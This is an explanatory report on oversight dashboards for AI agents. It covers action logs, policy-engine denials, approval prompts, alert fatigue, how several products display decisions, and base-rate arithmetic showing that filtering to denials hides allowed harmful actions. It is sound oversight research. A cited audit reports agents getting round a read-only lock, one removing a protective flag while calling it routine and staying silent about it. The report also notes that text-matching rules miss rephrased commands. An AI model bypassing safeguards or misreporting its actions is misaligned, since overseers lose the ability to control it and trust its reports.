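# Dashboards for overseeing autonomous AI agents: action streams, denial filters and alert fatigue

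## What an oversight dashboard is and what its operator has to do

An oversight dashboard is a screen that shows a person each action AI agents attempt and whether software allowed or blocked it. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by using software tools, with little step-by-step instruction. For example, someone might tell it to repair a billing program and leave it to work out the steps. Each use of a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, counts as one action. The person at the screen is the operator, who can stop the agent, correct it or approve its actions.

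Companies want such displays because agents increasingly edit files, run code and make payments. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of "action" tools, which let agents do these things, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. A wrong action can delete a folder before anybody has read about it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does no damage until somebody relies on it.

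### One action, from request to screen

Suppose a small company asks an agent to find out why its invoices show the wrong tax. The agent's language model can access files only by producing a structured request that names a tool and gives the details, such as which file to open. The program around the model passes this request to the policy engine, the software that checks each action against rules, before running anything.

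The policy engine returns one of three outcomes. On "allow", the tool runs and its result goes back to the model, which produces the next request. On "deny", the tool does not run and the model receives a refusal instead of a result. The agent then continues, sometimes trying another way to reach the same goal. On "ask", the agent halts until a person answers an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse that one action. A company that keeps answering the same prompt can write an allow rule, a standing permission that lets a class of actions run without a prompt.

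Every outcome goes into a log, and the dashboard displays the log entries as lines. The running list of actions and outcomes is the decision stream. For the invoice task it might look like this:

| Time | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Read the file that calculates tax | allow |
| 10:02:19 | Run the invoice tests | allow |
| 10:02:54 | Delete the folder of temporary test files | deny |
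| 10:03:07 | Change one line in the tax file | allow |
| 10:03:15 | Upload the error log to an outside debugging website | allow |

At 10:02:54 the agent requested a command that deletes a folder. One of the company's rules blocks every such command, so the policy engine returned "deny", the folder was not deleted, and a line appeared on the operator's screen. An action that the policy engine blocks before it takes effect is called a denial. The rule was broad, and the temporary files it protected were worthless. The problem is the upload at 10:03:15, which sent out an error log containing customers' names and addresses. It was allowed because somebody wrote an allow rule for that website months ago, and it looks as ordinary on the screen as the edit above it.

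An operator who doubts one of the five lines can open the trace, the full record of the agent's steps on the task, including any stated reasoning, but it is hard to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes such records as dense, lengthy and scattered across components, and adds that an agent's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions.

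### Misses, false alarms and how to count them

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which a person searches for signs of trouble in material that is mostly fine. This search can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a harmful action that the policy engine, a reviewer or the operator lets pass. The upload was a miss by the policy engine, and it becomes the operator's miss too if the operator doesn't react to the line. A false alarm is a harmless action that the software or a person blocks or flags, as with the temporary folder. Some companies use an automatic reviewer, a model that judges an agent's actions before a person does or instead of a person.

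Prevalence is the share of actions that are harmful, here one in five, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged or denied actions that are harmful, here zero out of one, or 0%. A real stream may have thousands of lines, and harmful actions may be much rarer than in this example. A system can have high precision and still miss many harmful actions. If a policy engine blocks only one action in a year and that action is harmful, its precision is 100%, no matter how many other harmful actions it let through.

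The screen shows neither proportion. The outcome column records only what the policy engine did with an action, so a person has to find out by other means whether the action was harmful.

### Four jobs that share a screen

"Human oversight" of an agent's actions covers at least four kinds of work, which give the operator very different amounts of power. The customer data upload is a useful example for comparing them.

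If the rule for that website had returned "ask", the agent would have stopped with the data still on the company's own machine. Answering approval prompts is the only one of the four jobs in which a single refusal prevents the whole harm. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), calls real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind because the operator can still intervene before the output takes effect. But the agent sits idle while it waits for an answer, and the prompts keep coming. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve.

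Watching a live stream is different because the agent does not wait for the operator. By the time the upload appears in the stream, the transfer has probably begun, and a small file finishes uploading within a second. A quick operator can interrupt a slow action, such as copying a large database, but mostly prevents later actions. Even that requires the stream to move slowly enough to read, and Mitchell and colleagues say that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents.

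In an alert queue, software scans the stream and flags suspicious actions, and the operator works through the flags. Srikumar and Nguyen treat logging actions, automatically detecting failures and having people review flags as separate steps, each requiring its own resources. Review is slow because it takes judgement. When a bank's agent triggers an alert while checking a new client, the reviewer has to know enough about banking to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one. Other alerts wait in the meantime, a problem security teams know well. If the operator reaches the upload after an hour, the data has already left the company, and the operator can only try to contain the damage by withdrawing the agent's access, blocking the website and asking its owners to delete the file. Srikumar and Nguyen write that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company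 data for two hours before anyone caught it.

Someone can search the log afterwards, perhaps weeks later, to answer a question such as which agents have sent anything to this website since spring. The company cannot undo the upload, but it can use the answer to identify the customers it should warn and to remove the allow rule so that the next agent does not repeat the mistake. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. It often draws on records collected over days or weeks and aims to prevent future harm, whereas real-time oversight stops or changes a single output. A search can find only what the company decided to record. Srikumar and Nguyen say that logging every reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive, and they advise companies to be selective.

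One person may do all four jobs on the same screen, which is probably why people often discuss them as if they were one. But a finding about one job doesn't necessarily apply to the others. Someone who reliably refuses bad requests at a prompt, when the agent is paused and there is only one action to consider, might still miss the same action as it scrolls past.

### Four ways in which attention fails

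Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of which need no action. Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that repeats in the same form, and it can occur even when the person has plenty of time. Loss of vigilance is the decline in attention during long periods of watching. Automation bias is the habit of deferring to a machine's verdict, even when it is wrong.

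The first two are obvious dangers wherever prompts or alerts repeat, while loss of vigilance is a danger for someone watching a quiet stream. Automation bias can arise at any point, because the display shows a machine's verdict beside each action. An operator who trusts the machine may see "allow" next to the upload and move on. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, links the bias to a system's record of reliable performance, which suggests that a long run of harmless actions could make an operator less careful.

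Expertise does not guarantee protection against automation bias. The EDPS describes an experiment, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced readers were susceptible too. Reading an X-ray image is very different from reading a decision stream, so the result shows only that the bias can affect trained people who are looking directly at the evidence.

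### Why there is a person at all

A company that doubts people can monitor an agent well could restrict the agent instead of relying on an operator. It could run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to anything valuable, or take away its riskier tools. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits matter, but object that they work only against failures somebody predicted. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that somebody has to judge an agent's actions as they happen, because designers build agents to be flexible and nobody can list and test every possible sequence of actions beforehand.

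This is a good argument for monitoring, but it also raises a problem for dashboards. People write deny rules for failures they predict, so the failures nobody predicted will tend to be among the allowed actions, unless the policy engine denies everything the company has not expressly permitted.

Lawmakers have nonetheless settled on human oversight as a safeguard. The best-known example is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems. The Act defines these partly by their use, such as recruitment, and partly by their role in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that repairs a company's own billing code probably would not.

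The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires a provider to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets its overseers "duly monitor its operation", with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The provider must also enable them to remain aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the text calls automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that explicit mention. Overseers must also be able to override the system's output and bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

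These clauses concern what an overseer is *able* to do. The first paragraph of Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but the article doesn't specify how many faults they must catch.

The duty also does not apply yet. The Act originally set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2027 for those that fall under product law. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

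Singapore's media and communications regulator, the IMDA, has written guidance specifically for AI agents. It recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly auditing the human oversight itself. Auditing the oversight implies that an operator's performance can deteriorate and that organisations therefore have to measure it.

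Doubts about that performance predate AI agents. In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes at length, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". Her argument applies only partly here, because a person needs no superhuman skill to see that customers' addresses should not go to an outside website. But the person does have to notice the line showing that action, and more recent research offers no general assurance that they will. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), found that the results on human oversight were mixed.

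Gaube and colleagues identify three preconditions for successful monitoring, all of which apply to the upload. The information has to be available, so the line must be on the operator's screen and not hidden by a filter. The operator has to detect it among the other lines, and then interpret it correctly, which here means knowing that the error log contains personal data. The operator also needs the authority and the means to intervene while there is still data to protect. Product descriptions and legal texts can show that a screen displays the line and that a stop button exists, but not whether an operator notices the action that matters in time to act.

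## What current products show: records, views and controls

Several products already display what agents do. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs an agent inside a sandbox and controls its connections to the outside. Rampart checks an agent's commands and shows them in a live feed. GitLab, a platform for storing and building code, has a trial feature that sets a rule for each tool. Splunk sells monitoring software that charts how a company's rules affected its agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has its own permission system and lists recently blocked actions.

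Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit includes a dashboard that shows a company's agents in real time and is meant to ensure their health, trust and compliance, according to the trade publication Cloud Wars. Such a dashboard might list every action or only summarise which agents are running properly. An operator would be much more likely to notice a bad upload in a list of actions than in a summary.

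### Where the software intercepts an action

OpenShell routes an agent's outbound connections through a proxy, a program that relays network traffic. A policy engine decides whether to allow each connection, and OpenShell logs the decision. Rampart acts earlier, intercepting tool calls with hooks, which are small programs that run at fixed points in an agent's operation. It covers calls to run commands, read and write files, fetch web pages and use outside tools.

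Which actions a product shows depends on where it intercepts them. Suppose the invoice agent writes and runs a short script that uploads the error log. Rampart would record the command that starts the script, which might not mention any website. OpenShell would record the connection to the website, whichever program opened it. But OpenShell's live display would not show the agent deleting the temporary test files, because that needs no connection. OpenShell does limit which folders an agent can use, but according to NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging*, its file events record the setup of those limits and go to a separate log.

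Rules that inspect the text of a command can also miss the same operation written differently. In Anthropic's example, a Claude Code rule blocks commands starting with `git push`, which sends code to a shared repository, but does not block `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for restrictions that must hold however an agent writes a command.

GitLab's feature checks each call just before the tool runs, taking into account the user's role and whether the tool reads, changes or deletes something. According to GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, setting a tool to "Always Deny" hides it from the agent. Claude Code also removes a tool when a rule denies every use of it. An agent will rarely request a tool that is missing from its list, so a strict rule may produce very few denials. A low denial count can therefore mean that the agent behaved well, or that the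 company removed the tools the agent would have misused.

Splunk calls its rules "controls," and a company can run one before or after the step it checks. A control that runs after an upload may still stop the agent from continuing, but it presumably cannot undo the upload.

### One record, field by field

NVIDIA's documentation includes a record of one denied connection. In the log it is a single line, which the table takes apart from left to right:

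| Part of the line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `2026-04-01T04:04:32.690Z` | Date and time, to the thousandth of a second |
| `OCSF` | A security event in the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, a shared format for such records. Other lines in the same log are internal diagnostics |
| `NET:OPEN` | The kind of event: a program tried to open a network connection |
| `[MED]` | Severity, here medium |
| `DENIED` | The outcome |
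| `/usr/bin/curl(64)` | The program that made the attempt, here curl, a common tool for transferring data, and its process number |
| `httpbin.org:443` | The destination and its port, the numbered channel on that machine. Port 443 normally carries encrypted web traffic |
| `policy:-` | The name of the rule that matched. The dash means that none did |
| `engine:opa` | The component that decided, here Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine |
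| `reason:no matching policy` | Why it decided this way: no rule allowed the connection |

The record does not contain the agent's task, its reason for making the connection or the data it was trying to send. For web requests, OpenShell can add a second line with the full web address and the type of request. One allowed request in NVIDIA's sample log produces both lines, so an operator cannot count actions by counting lines.

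NVIDIA tags allowed connections as informational and denied ones as medium, so an operator might mistake a tag that follows the outcome for an estimate of danger. The upload of customers' addresses would carry the lowest tag. A company can add a program that inspects outgoing content. In NVIDIA's example of one allowed request, the log has an informational line for the request and a separate medium-severity line reporting that the content matched something on the company's list. Without such a program, OpenShell's line for the upload would look just like the line for a harmless transfer to the same website.

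The records in Rampart's *Live Dashboard* have different fields: the time, an event number, the tool, the agent, the session (the code project and branch), the outcome, the command, a short message and the rule that applied. Rampart's sample record shows a blocked deletion of temporary files, much like the false alarm in the invoice example. It includes the whole command, so a programmer can see at once that little was at stake. An operator who doesn't recognize the destination in an OpenShell record has less information for judging the risk.

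When OpenShell denies a request, it also sends the agent an error that can include the reason. If the company has turned on the policy advisor, some of these errors also include instructions for the agent to propose the narrowest rule that would permit the request, wait for the new rule to load and try again.

### From the log to the screen

A supervisor program outside the sandbox sends OpenShell's events to a gateway, which passes them to the operator's terminal. According to NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs*, the gateway keeps up to 2,000 recent lines for each sandbox in memory and loses them when it restarts or when somebody deletes the sandbox. If an agent makes one web request a second, and each request produces two lines as in NVIDIA's sample, the stored lines cover about 17 minutes. The link between supervisor and gateway can also drop events when it is busy or disconnected.

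The supervisor also writes its own log files but keeps only the three most recent daily ones. Under Docker, a common system for running programs in isolation, even those are lost when the supervisor's container stops. NVIDIA's *Observability Overview* describes how to export the events to outside storage, but a company has to turn the export on.

NVIDIA warns that neither the live stream nor the local files guarantee a complete history. Yet its promotional text *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026) advertises a "complete decision log". The warning is more credible because NVIDIA explains in detail how records get lost. To search for what an agent sent out months earlier, a company would need to have exported its records.

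According to its documentation, Rampart can handle more than 1,000 events a second and display each decision in less than 50 milliseconds, although another passage gives the delay as less than 100 milliseconds. At that event rate, the short delay helps only an operator who filters the feed or waits for approval prompts.

### Default views and filters

Rampart's terminal display initially shows all events, keeping the latest in view alongside running totals. The example screen has 1,247 events, of which 1,201 have the outcome "allow", 12 "deny" and 34 "watch", which means the command runs but is marked in yellow. In the browser version, the operator can filter by tool, outcome, agent or session, and search past events by date. Filtering the example events by "deny" would leave 12 lines and hide the 34 that the company had marked for watching. These figures are illustrative rather than measured,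 but they give an idea of how much a filter can shorten the list.

OpenShell's terminal display shows network activity live. Command-line options filter the log by time or severity, and NVIDIA supplies text searches for finding denials. These searches depend on the exact wording of the records. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to test sandbox policies in audit mode* (March 2026) recommends filtering for connections marked "action=deny", but the sample records in *Sandbox Logging* use the word "DENIED" instead. Searching those records for "action=deny" would return an empty list, the same result as for an agent that broke no rules.

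Splunk's product opens on a table of traces and has a separate view with charts. One chart divides outcomes into "deny", "steer" and "observe". Steering changes or redirects what an agent does, following instructions the company wrote in advance. "Observe" covers everything that went ahead, including requests that triggered a warning, so the chart does not separate warnings from routine activity. To tell them apart, the operator has to open a trace and select a control. The screen then shows which check ran, whether the request matched its criteria and with what confidence.

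Claude Code has a list that contains only denials. In its auto mode, a second model, rather than the user, reviews many of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, when that model blocks an action, the user gets a notification and the action appears under a tab called "Recently blocked". Claude Code also blocks an action if a separate safety check refuses the reviewing model's request or if the model's answer is unreadable, but in those cases the user gets no notification and the tab shows no entry. Anthropic does not describe a similar tab for actions that the reviewing model allowed.

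GitLab's documentation describes a card that appears when an agent needs approval, but no running list. The documentation is unclear about whether users see these cards by default. It first gives "Always Ask" as the default for tools that change or delete things, but later gives "Always Allow" as the default for tools with no rule set.

### What the operator can do from the display

Rampart and GitLab hold an action that needs approval until someone answers the request. Rampart's example is a command that would change a company's live system. The entry shows the command, the rule, the agent, the session and a message that deployments need approval, with "Approve" and "Deny" buttons. If the operator approves, the command runs immediately, and the record then shows who approved it and when, which in the example is five seconds after the request. GitLab's card names the tool, describes the action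 and has "Approve" and "Reject" buttons.

OpenShell blocks the connection first, then lets the operator allow it. NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* describes a prompt that shows the destination, the program and, where available, the request type and path. Approval adds the destination to the sandbox's rules until the sandbox stops, so it covers more than one action. An operator who approves a website so that the agent can read a help page may also have approved a later upload to it, although the request type in the prompt did not indicate this.

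A Claude Code user can approve an entry in the "Recently blocked" tab to let the agent retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code resumes prompting the user. If the user answers "No" to a prompt without a comment, the agent usually stops working until the next instruction. Rampart's documentation describes buttons for pending requests but none for halting an agent whose actions the rules allow. Splunk's documentation describes no live intervention.

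| Product | Point of interception | Outcomes | Default view | Filters | Live intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Proxy between the sandbox and the network | Allowed, denied | Live feed of network activity | Time, severity, text search | Approve a blocked destination until the sandbox stops |
| Rampart | Hooks, before a tool call runs | Allow, deny, watch, ask | Live feed of all events | Tool, outcome, agent, session, date | Approve or deny a waiting action |
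| GitLab (trial version) | Between the agent and the tool | Allow, ask, deny | Approval card; no stream described | None described | Approve or reject a waiting action |
| Splunk | Before or after a model or tool step | Deny, steer, observe | Table of traces | Time, control, group of controls | None described |
| Claude Code | Before a tool call runs | Allow, ask, deny | Session transcript, with recent blocks in a separate tab | None described for the tab | Answer prompts; approve a retry of a blocked action |

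Approvals also differ in how long they last. OpenShell's expire with the sandbox, whereas choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" for a command in Claude Code saves an allow rule for future sessions in the same code repository. This can leave a company with a months-old rule like the one that allowed the invoice agent's upload. Rampart has a tab for viewing rules, Claude Code lists each rule with the file it comes from, and OpenShell keeps a history of changes. Operators have to look there because an "allow" in the stream doesn't show how old the rule is or whether anybody still wants it.

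### What approval prompts contain

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security add-ons, using data up to April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 production systems could pause an agent and ask a person for approval.

Most of these systems prompt the user to approve a single command or tool call. Some prompt the user to approve something larger, such as the agent's whole plan, or a request for wider permissions. Claude Code and the coding agent Devin also show changes to files as a "diff", which compares the old and new text.

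The information shown with the question varies more. ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus, in its default setting, ask whether to allow an action but give no context. Other systems show the raw text of the command, which programmers can usually judge but most other people cannot. A few add an explanation of the risk, and a few give an expandable summary. Wang and colleagues conclude that the raw command on a single line is the most common form in production. They also call it the least informative, although by their own description the prompts without context contain even less.

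For the upload, a raw command would show that a file was about to be sent to a named website, but not that the file contained customers' addresses. A diff shows a person the content they have to judge, but the survey found diffs only for changes to files and code. An upload prompt could in principle show the first few lines of the file.

Claude Code's current permission prompt shows a label above the command. In Anthropic's example, the label for `npm test` is "Run the test suite". If, as seems likely, the agent's own model writes these labels, a person who reads only the label is relying on the agent's description of what it is about to do. Two of the prompt's four answers reduce future prompts, one by saving an allow rule and the other by switching to auto mode.

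The survey is useful for comparing designs, but it is limited evidence of how people use them. Wang and colleagues worked from public documentation, company blogs and similar material, and ran no user study. They counted the systems that offer a given kind of prompt, but users may rarely see that prompt. Their claim that no deployed system trusts a model alone to judge whether an action is safe is also out of date. Anthropic has since made auto mode the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in a popular code editor. Fixed rules still apply in auto mode, but a model makes many of the decisions that used to go to the user.

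### Tests with operators

Only a test with operators could show whether these filters and buttons help people catch more harmful actions. NVIDIA, Rampart, GitLab and Splunk report no such test in their documentation of these features, though any of them may have published one elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's own testing. Anthropic was announcing the feature, so it had an interest in the result. The test compared a model with people who review commands, which makes it relevant to approval prompts. It doesn't show whether an operator would spot the invoice agent's upload in a moving stream, or think to look for it after opening a tab that lists only blocked actions.

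## Filtering to denials: what the shorter list keeps and hides

Filtering a decision stream to denials gives an operator a list short enough to read. The list's usefulness depends on how often agents attempt something harmful and how often the policy engine misjudges an action. Companies seldom know either rate, so the example below uses invented ones.

### An invented shift of 20,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents attempt 20,000 actions in one shift, 20 of them harmful. The policy engine denies 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. The filtered list then has about 218 lines, 18 for harmful actions and about 200 for harmless ones. The other 19,782 actions go ahead, including two harmful ones.

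The precision of the list is 18 divided by 218, or about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve lines are false alarms. The policy engine catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly denies only 1% of harmless ones. But there are 999 harmless actions for every harmful one, so the false alarms far outnumber the harmful actions it catches.

The general formula has three inputs. Let *p* be the prevalence, *d* the share of harmful actions that the policy engine denies, and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless actions that it denies. Then:

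precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

In the example, this gives 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or 0.083. The table below changes one input at a time, and its fractions are averages over many shifts.

| Change to the example | Denials | Harmful denials | Precision | Harmful actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 218 | 18 | 8% | 2 |
| 200 harmful actions instead of 20 | 378 | 180 | 48% | 20 |
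| 2 harmful actions instead of 20 | 202 | 1.8 | 0.9% | 0.2 |
| False-alarm rate of 5% instead of 1% | 1,017 | 18 | 1.8% | 2 |
| False-alarm rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | 38 | 18 | 47% | 2 |
| Policy engine denies 50% of harmful actions instead of 90% | 210 | 10 | 5% | 10 |

A lower false-alarm rate improves the list far more than better detection does. Denying every harmful action would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. The bottom row shows the risk of judging a policy engine by its denials. When the engine catches only half of the harmful actions, the list shrinks by eight lines, which is easy to miss, but the number of harmful actions that go ahead rises from two to ten.

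Security researchers met this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the formula to software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. If the software flagged all 20 and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be.

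*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisited Axelsson's question and put the false-alarm rate of most detectors of unusual behaviour at around 1% of harmless events, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. A policy engine that applies written rules could do better or worse, depending on how broadly the company wrote the rules.

Two experiments with agents hint that precision can be low in practice, although neither measured it directly. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) replayed 241 denied attempts to change data as if they had been approved. The replay changed data in 110 runs, and in four of these an attacker reached a goal that the denial had prevented. The other 106 changes were not necessarily harmless, since nearly all the denied requests differed in substance from what a correct solution would have done.

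In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) put a policy engine in front of five language models acting as customer service agents for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. When agents learned only that a call had not gone through, the engine blocked 983 calls. Without the engine, the same models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. The two numbers come from separate runs, and agents often repeated a blocked call, so dividing 33 by 983 does not give the share of blocked calls that would have changed something. Still, many of the blocked calls would probably have failed anyway or changed nothing.

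### How long the two lists take to read

Reading all 20,000 actions in the invented shift would take nearly 17 hours at three seconds a line. Reviewing the 218 denials would take 109 minutes at 30 seconds a line. One operator can therefore review every denial with most of the shift left over, but nobody could finish the full stream.

Thirty seconds per denial is a reasonable guess. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers approved or refused actions that an agent proposed. The median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much information the screen showed. Three seconds is enough to recognise a familiar command, but hardly enough to open the trace. If the operator spent 30 seconds on every action, as on each denial, the full stream would take 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

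The filter helps less as companies run more agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms per million harmless actions. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 83 hours, so a company with that many actions would need to filter its denials too.

Making people read more might not solve the problem either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each action that software refers to them, and finds that beyond some point more referrals make the outcome less safe. The model assumes how fatigue works and isn't based on a study of people, so it shows that reading more could backfire, but not how many lines it would take.

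### Where the harm is

The policy engine stopped all 218 denied actions before they took effect. Any damage the agents did during the shift came from the two harmful actions it allowed, and the filter hides both. Even an operator who reads the filtered list without error will find only the 18 harmful attempts that were blocked.

This follows from what a denial is, so it would be true at any prevalence and any false-alarm rate. There are a few exceptions. Blocking a harmless action can do damage, for instance if the agent was restoring a backup. Where the operator can approve a request after the software has blocked it, as in OpenShell, a careless approval can let a harmful action through.

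When harm is rare, almost any filter will leave a list that looks clean, so it is not very reassuring that 99.99% of the allowed actions are harmless. If the policy engine had denied no harmful actions at all, 20 of about 19,800 allowed actions would be harmful, and 99.9% would still be harmless. Axelsson noticed the same thing in his example, where no alarm nearly always meant no intruder, however bad the software was at detecting intruders.

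The two missed actions are also likely to be harder to recognise than the 18 denied ones, because deny rules cover failures that somebody predicted. A missed action may be harmful only because of earlier steps. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) describes an agent that sends a promotional email draft to an outside marketing platform. This is a routine step in such work, and people can see the danger only if they work out that an earlier step put internal pricing information into the draft.

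### What the denials are good for

The denials are still useful. In the invented shift, a line in the filtered list is about 80 times as likely to be harmful as a line picked at random from the full stream. The denials are the obvious place for an operator to check whether any agent is trying to do something it shouldn't.

A denied request still matters because the agent keeps running afterward. It may be following instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, and its next request may be one that no rule covers. An operator who sees the denial can stop the agent before it makes that request. The list has to update live, because an operator who opens it only at the end of a shift may see the denial hours late.

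Denials also reveal faulty rules, which a list of allowed actions would not, and the false alarms are the useful entries for this purpose. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports 64 denials in seven weeks of ordinary research work with a coding agent. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line and only one command contained something that a rule guarded, but the software refused the harmless commands too. Anyone who reads ten such entries will see that the rules apply to whole lines when they should apply to single commands.

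The denials in the customer service experiment were more varied. The policy engine stopped 1,702 calls across two versions of the test. Sankar and colleagues counted 338 changes that the customer had not confirmed and 268 calls that concerned something belonging to a different customer. Another 551 did not fit the agent's set of tools, mostly because telephone company agents tried to operate the customer's own device. Two rules stricter than the company policy accounted for 164 more, and 72 were faults in the connecting software. A screen with only an outcome column would show all of these as "deny", although an operator should respond to them in different ways, by stopping an agent, correcting its instructions, loosening a rule or repairing a program.

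Some agents keep trying after a denial. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that about a third of coding-agent test runs under strict security settings (675 of 2,051) had at least one denial. Runs in which the software blocked outbound network access averaged 10.5 such denials, compared with 1.4 for runs that lacked some system privilege. Five of the 88 tasks produced half of all denials. A list like this is easier to read than its length suggests, because much of it is a few agents failing repeatedly at the same things.

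### Filters that include allowed actions

A denial may be most useful as a reason to read the rest of the session. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took the opening parts of 100 real coding sessions and had three recent models continue them. Another model played the user and simulated the computer's responses. In one scenario, the agent got a denial when it tried to change a read-only file. In 87 to 94 of the 100 continuations, depending on the model, the agent then tried to unlock the file or write the same content another way.

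OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, first tried to restore its permission to write. When that was denied too, it found a protective flag on the file and removed it. It described each step as a routine repair and did not mention in its next 60 messages that it had unlocked anything. Lim and Neo observe that a user reading the log would see an agent fixing a file and would not realise that it was removing a safeguard.

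A file might be read-only by mistake, which could excuse the models' attempts to get round the lock. When the instructions expressly forbade changing such files, only Moonshot's Kimi K3 still tried, in 13 of 100 continuations, while the other two models stopped completely. The simulated file system, not a policy engine, blocked the edits in this test. A display that shows only the policy engine's verdicts would therefore list a failed edit as "allow", because the engine had permitted the attempt. To send an operator to the right session, the display would have to count failed commands as well as denials.

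Reading whole sessions is one of several ways to bring allowed actions back onto the screen. To compare how long they take, suppose the 20,000 actions come from 200 sessions of 100 actions each. Suppose also that the operator spends 30 seconds on each line a filter picks out, and three seconds on each line when reading a whole session.

| View | Keeps | Loses | Cost in the invented shift |
|---|---|---|---|
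| Severity ranking | Kinds of action that the company considers dangerous, allowed or denied | Harmful actions of a kind ranked low | 100 minutes for the top 200 lines |
| Grouped duplicates | One line for each distinct denial, with a count | Differences within a group, and all allowed actions | About 70 minutes instead of 109 |
| First-seen actions | Allowed actions unlike any in the log | Harm that resembles something agents have done before | About 100 minutes if 1% of allowed actions are new |
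| Whole session after a denial | What the agent did before and after | Sessions with no denial | 5.5 hours if a third of sessions contain a denial |
| Links between related steps | Steps that are harmful only in combination | Connections that the software did not record | About $56 for an automated check, plus review of its findings |
| Random sample of allowed actions | A fair picture of what the policy engine lets through | Nearly all rare harms | 100 minutes for 200 lines |

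A severity ranking is useful only if it reflects an action's possible consequences. OpenShell's severity tags mostly reflect whether an action was allowed or denied, so sorting by them would put the denials on top. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and having people review actions that are irreversible, novel, high-impact or directed outside the organisation. A ranking like this would put the invoice agent's upload near the top even though a rule allowed it. Its weakness is that, as with deny rules, somebody has to decide in advance which kinds of action are dangerous, although it is easier to predict that uploads can be harmful than which upload will be.

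The ranking also depends on what the log contains. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) compares a model that examined every action with one that examined only the actions a filter selected. The filter cut the reading by about 69% but lowered the share of unsafe runs caught from 81.5% to 72.8%, partly because the log recorded clicks by number, without the button's text.

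Grouping duplicates is the easiest improvement. In the customer service experiment, the 983 blocked calls came from 620 distinct actions. If the 218 denials in the invented shift repeated at the same rate, grouping would leave about 137 lines and save the operator 40 minutes. The risk is that a group can hide differences between denials. OpenShell's software can group denials by destination, port and program, according to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*. An attempt to read a help page could therefore be grouped with an attempt to upload a file to the same website, and an operator who sees "×12" next to a familiar address might not open the group.

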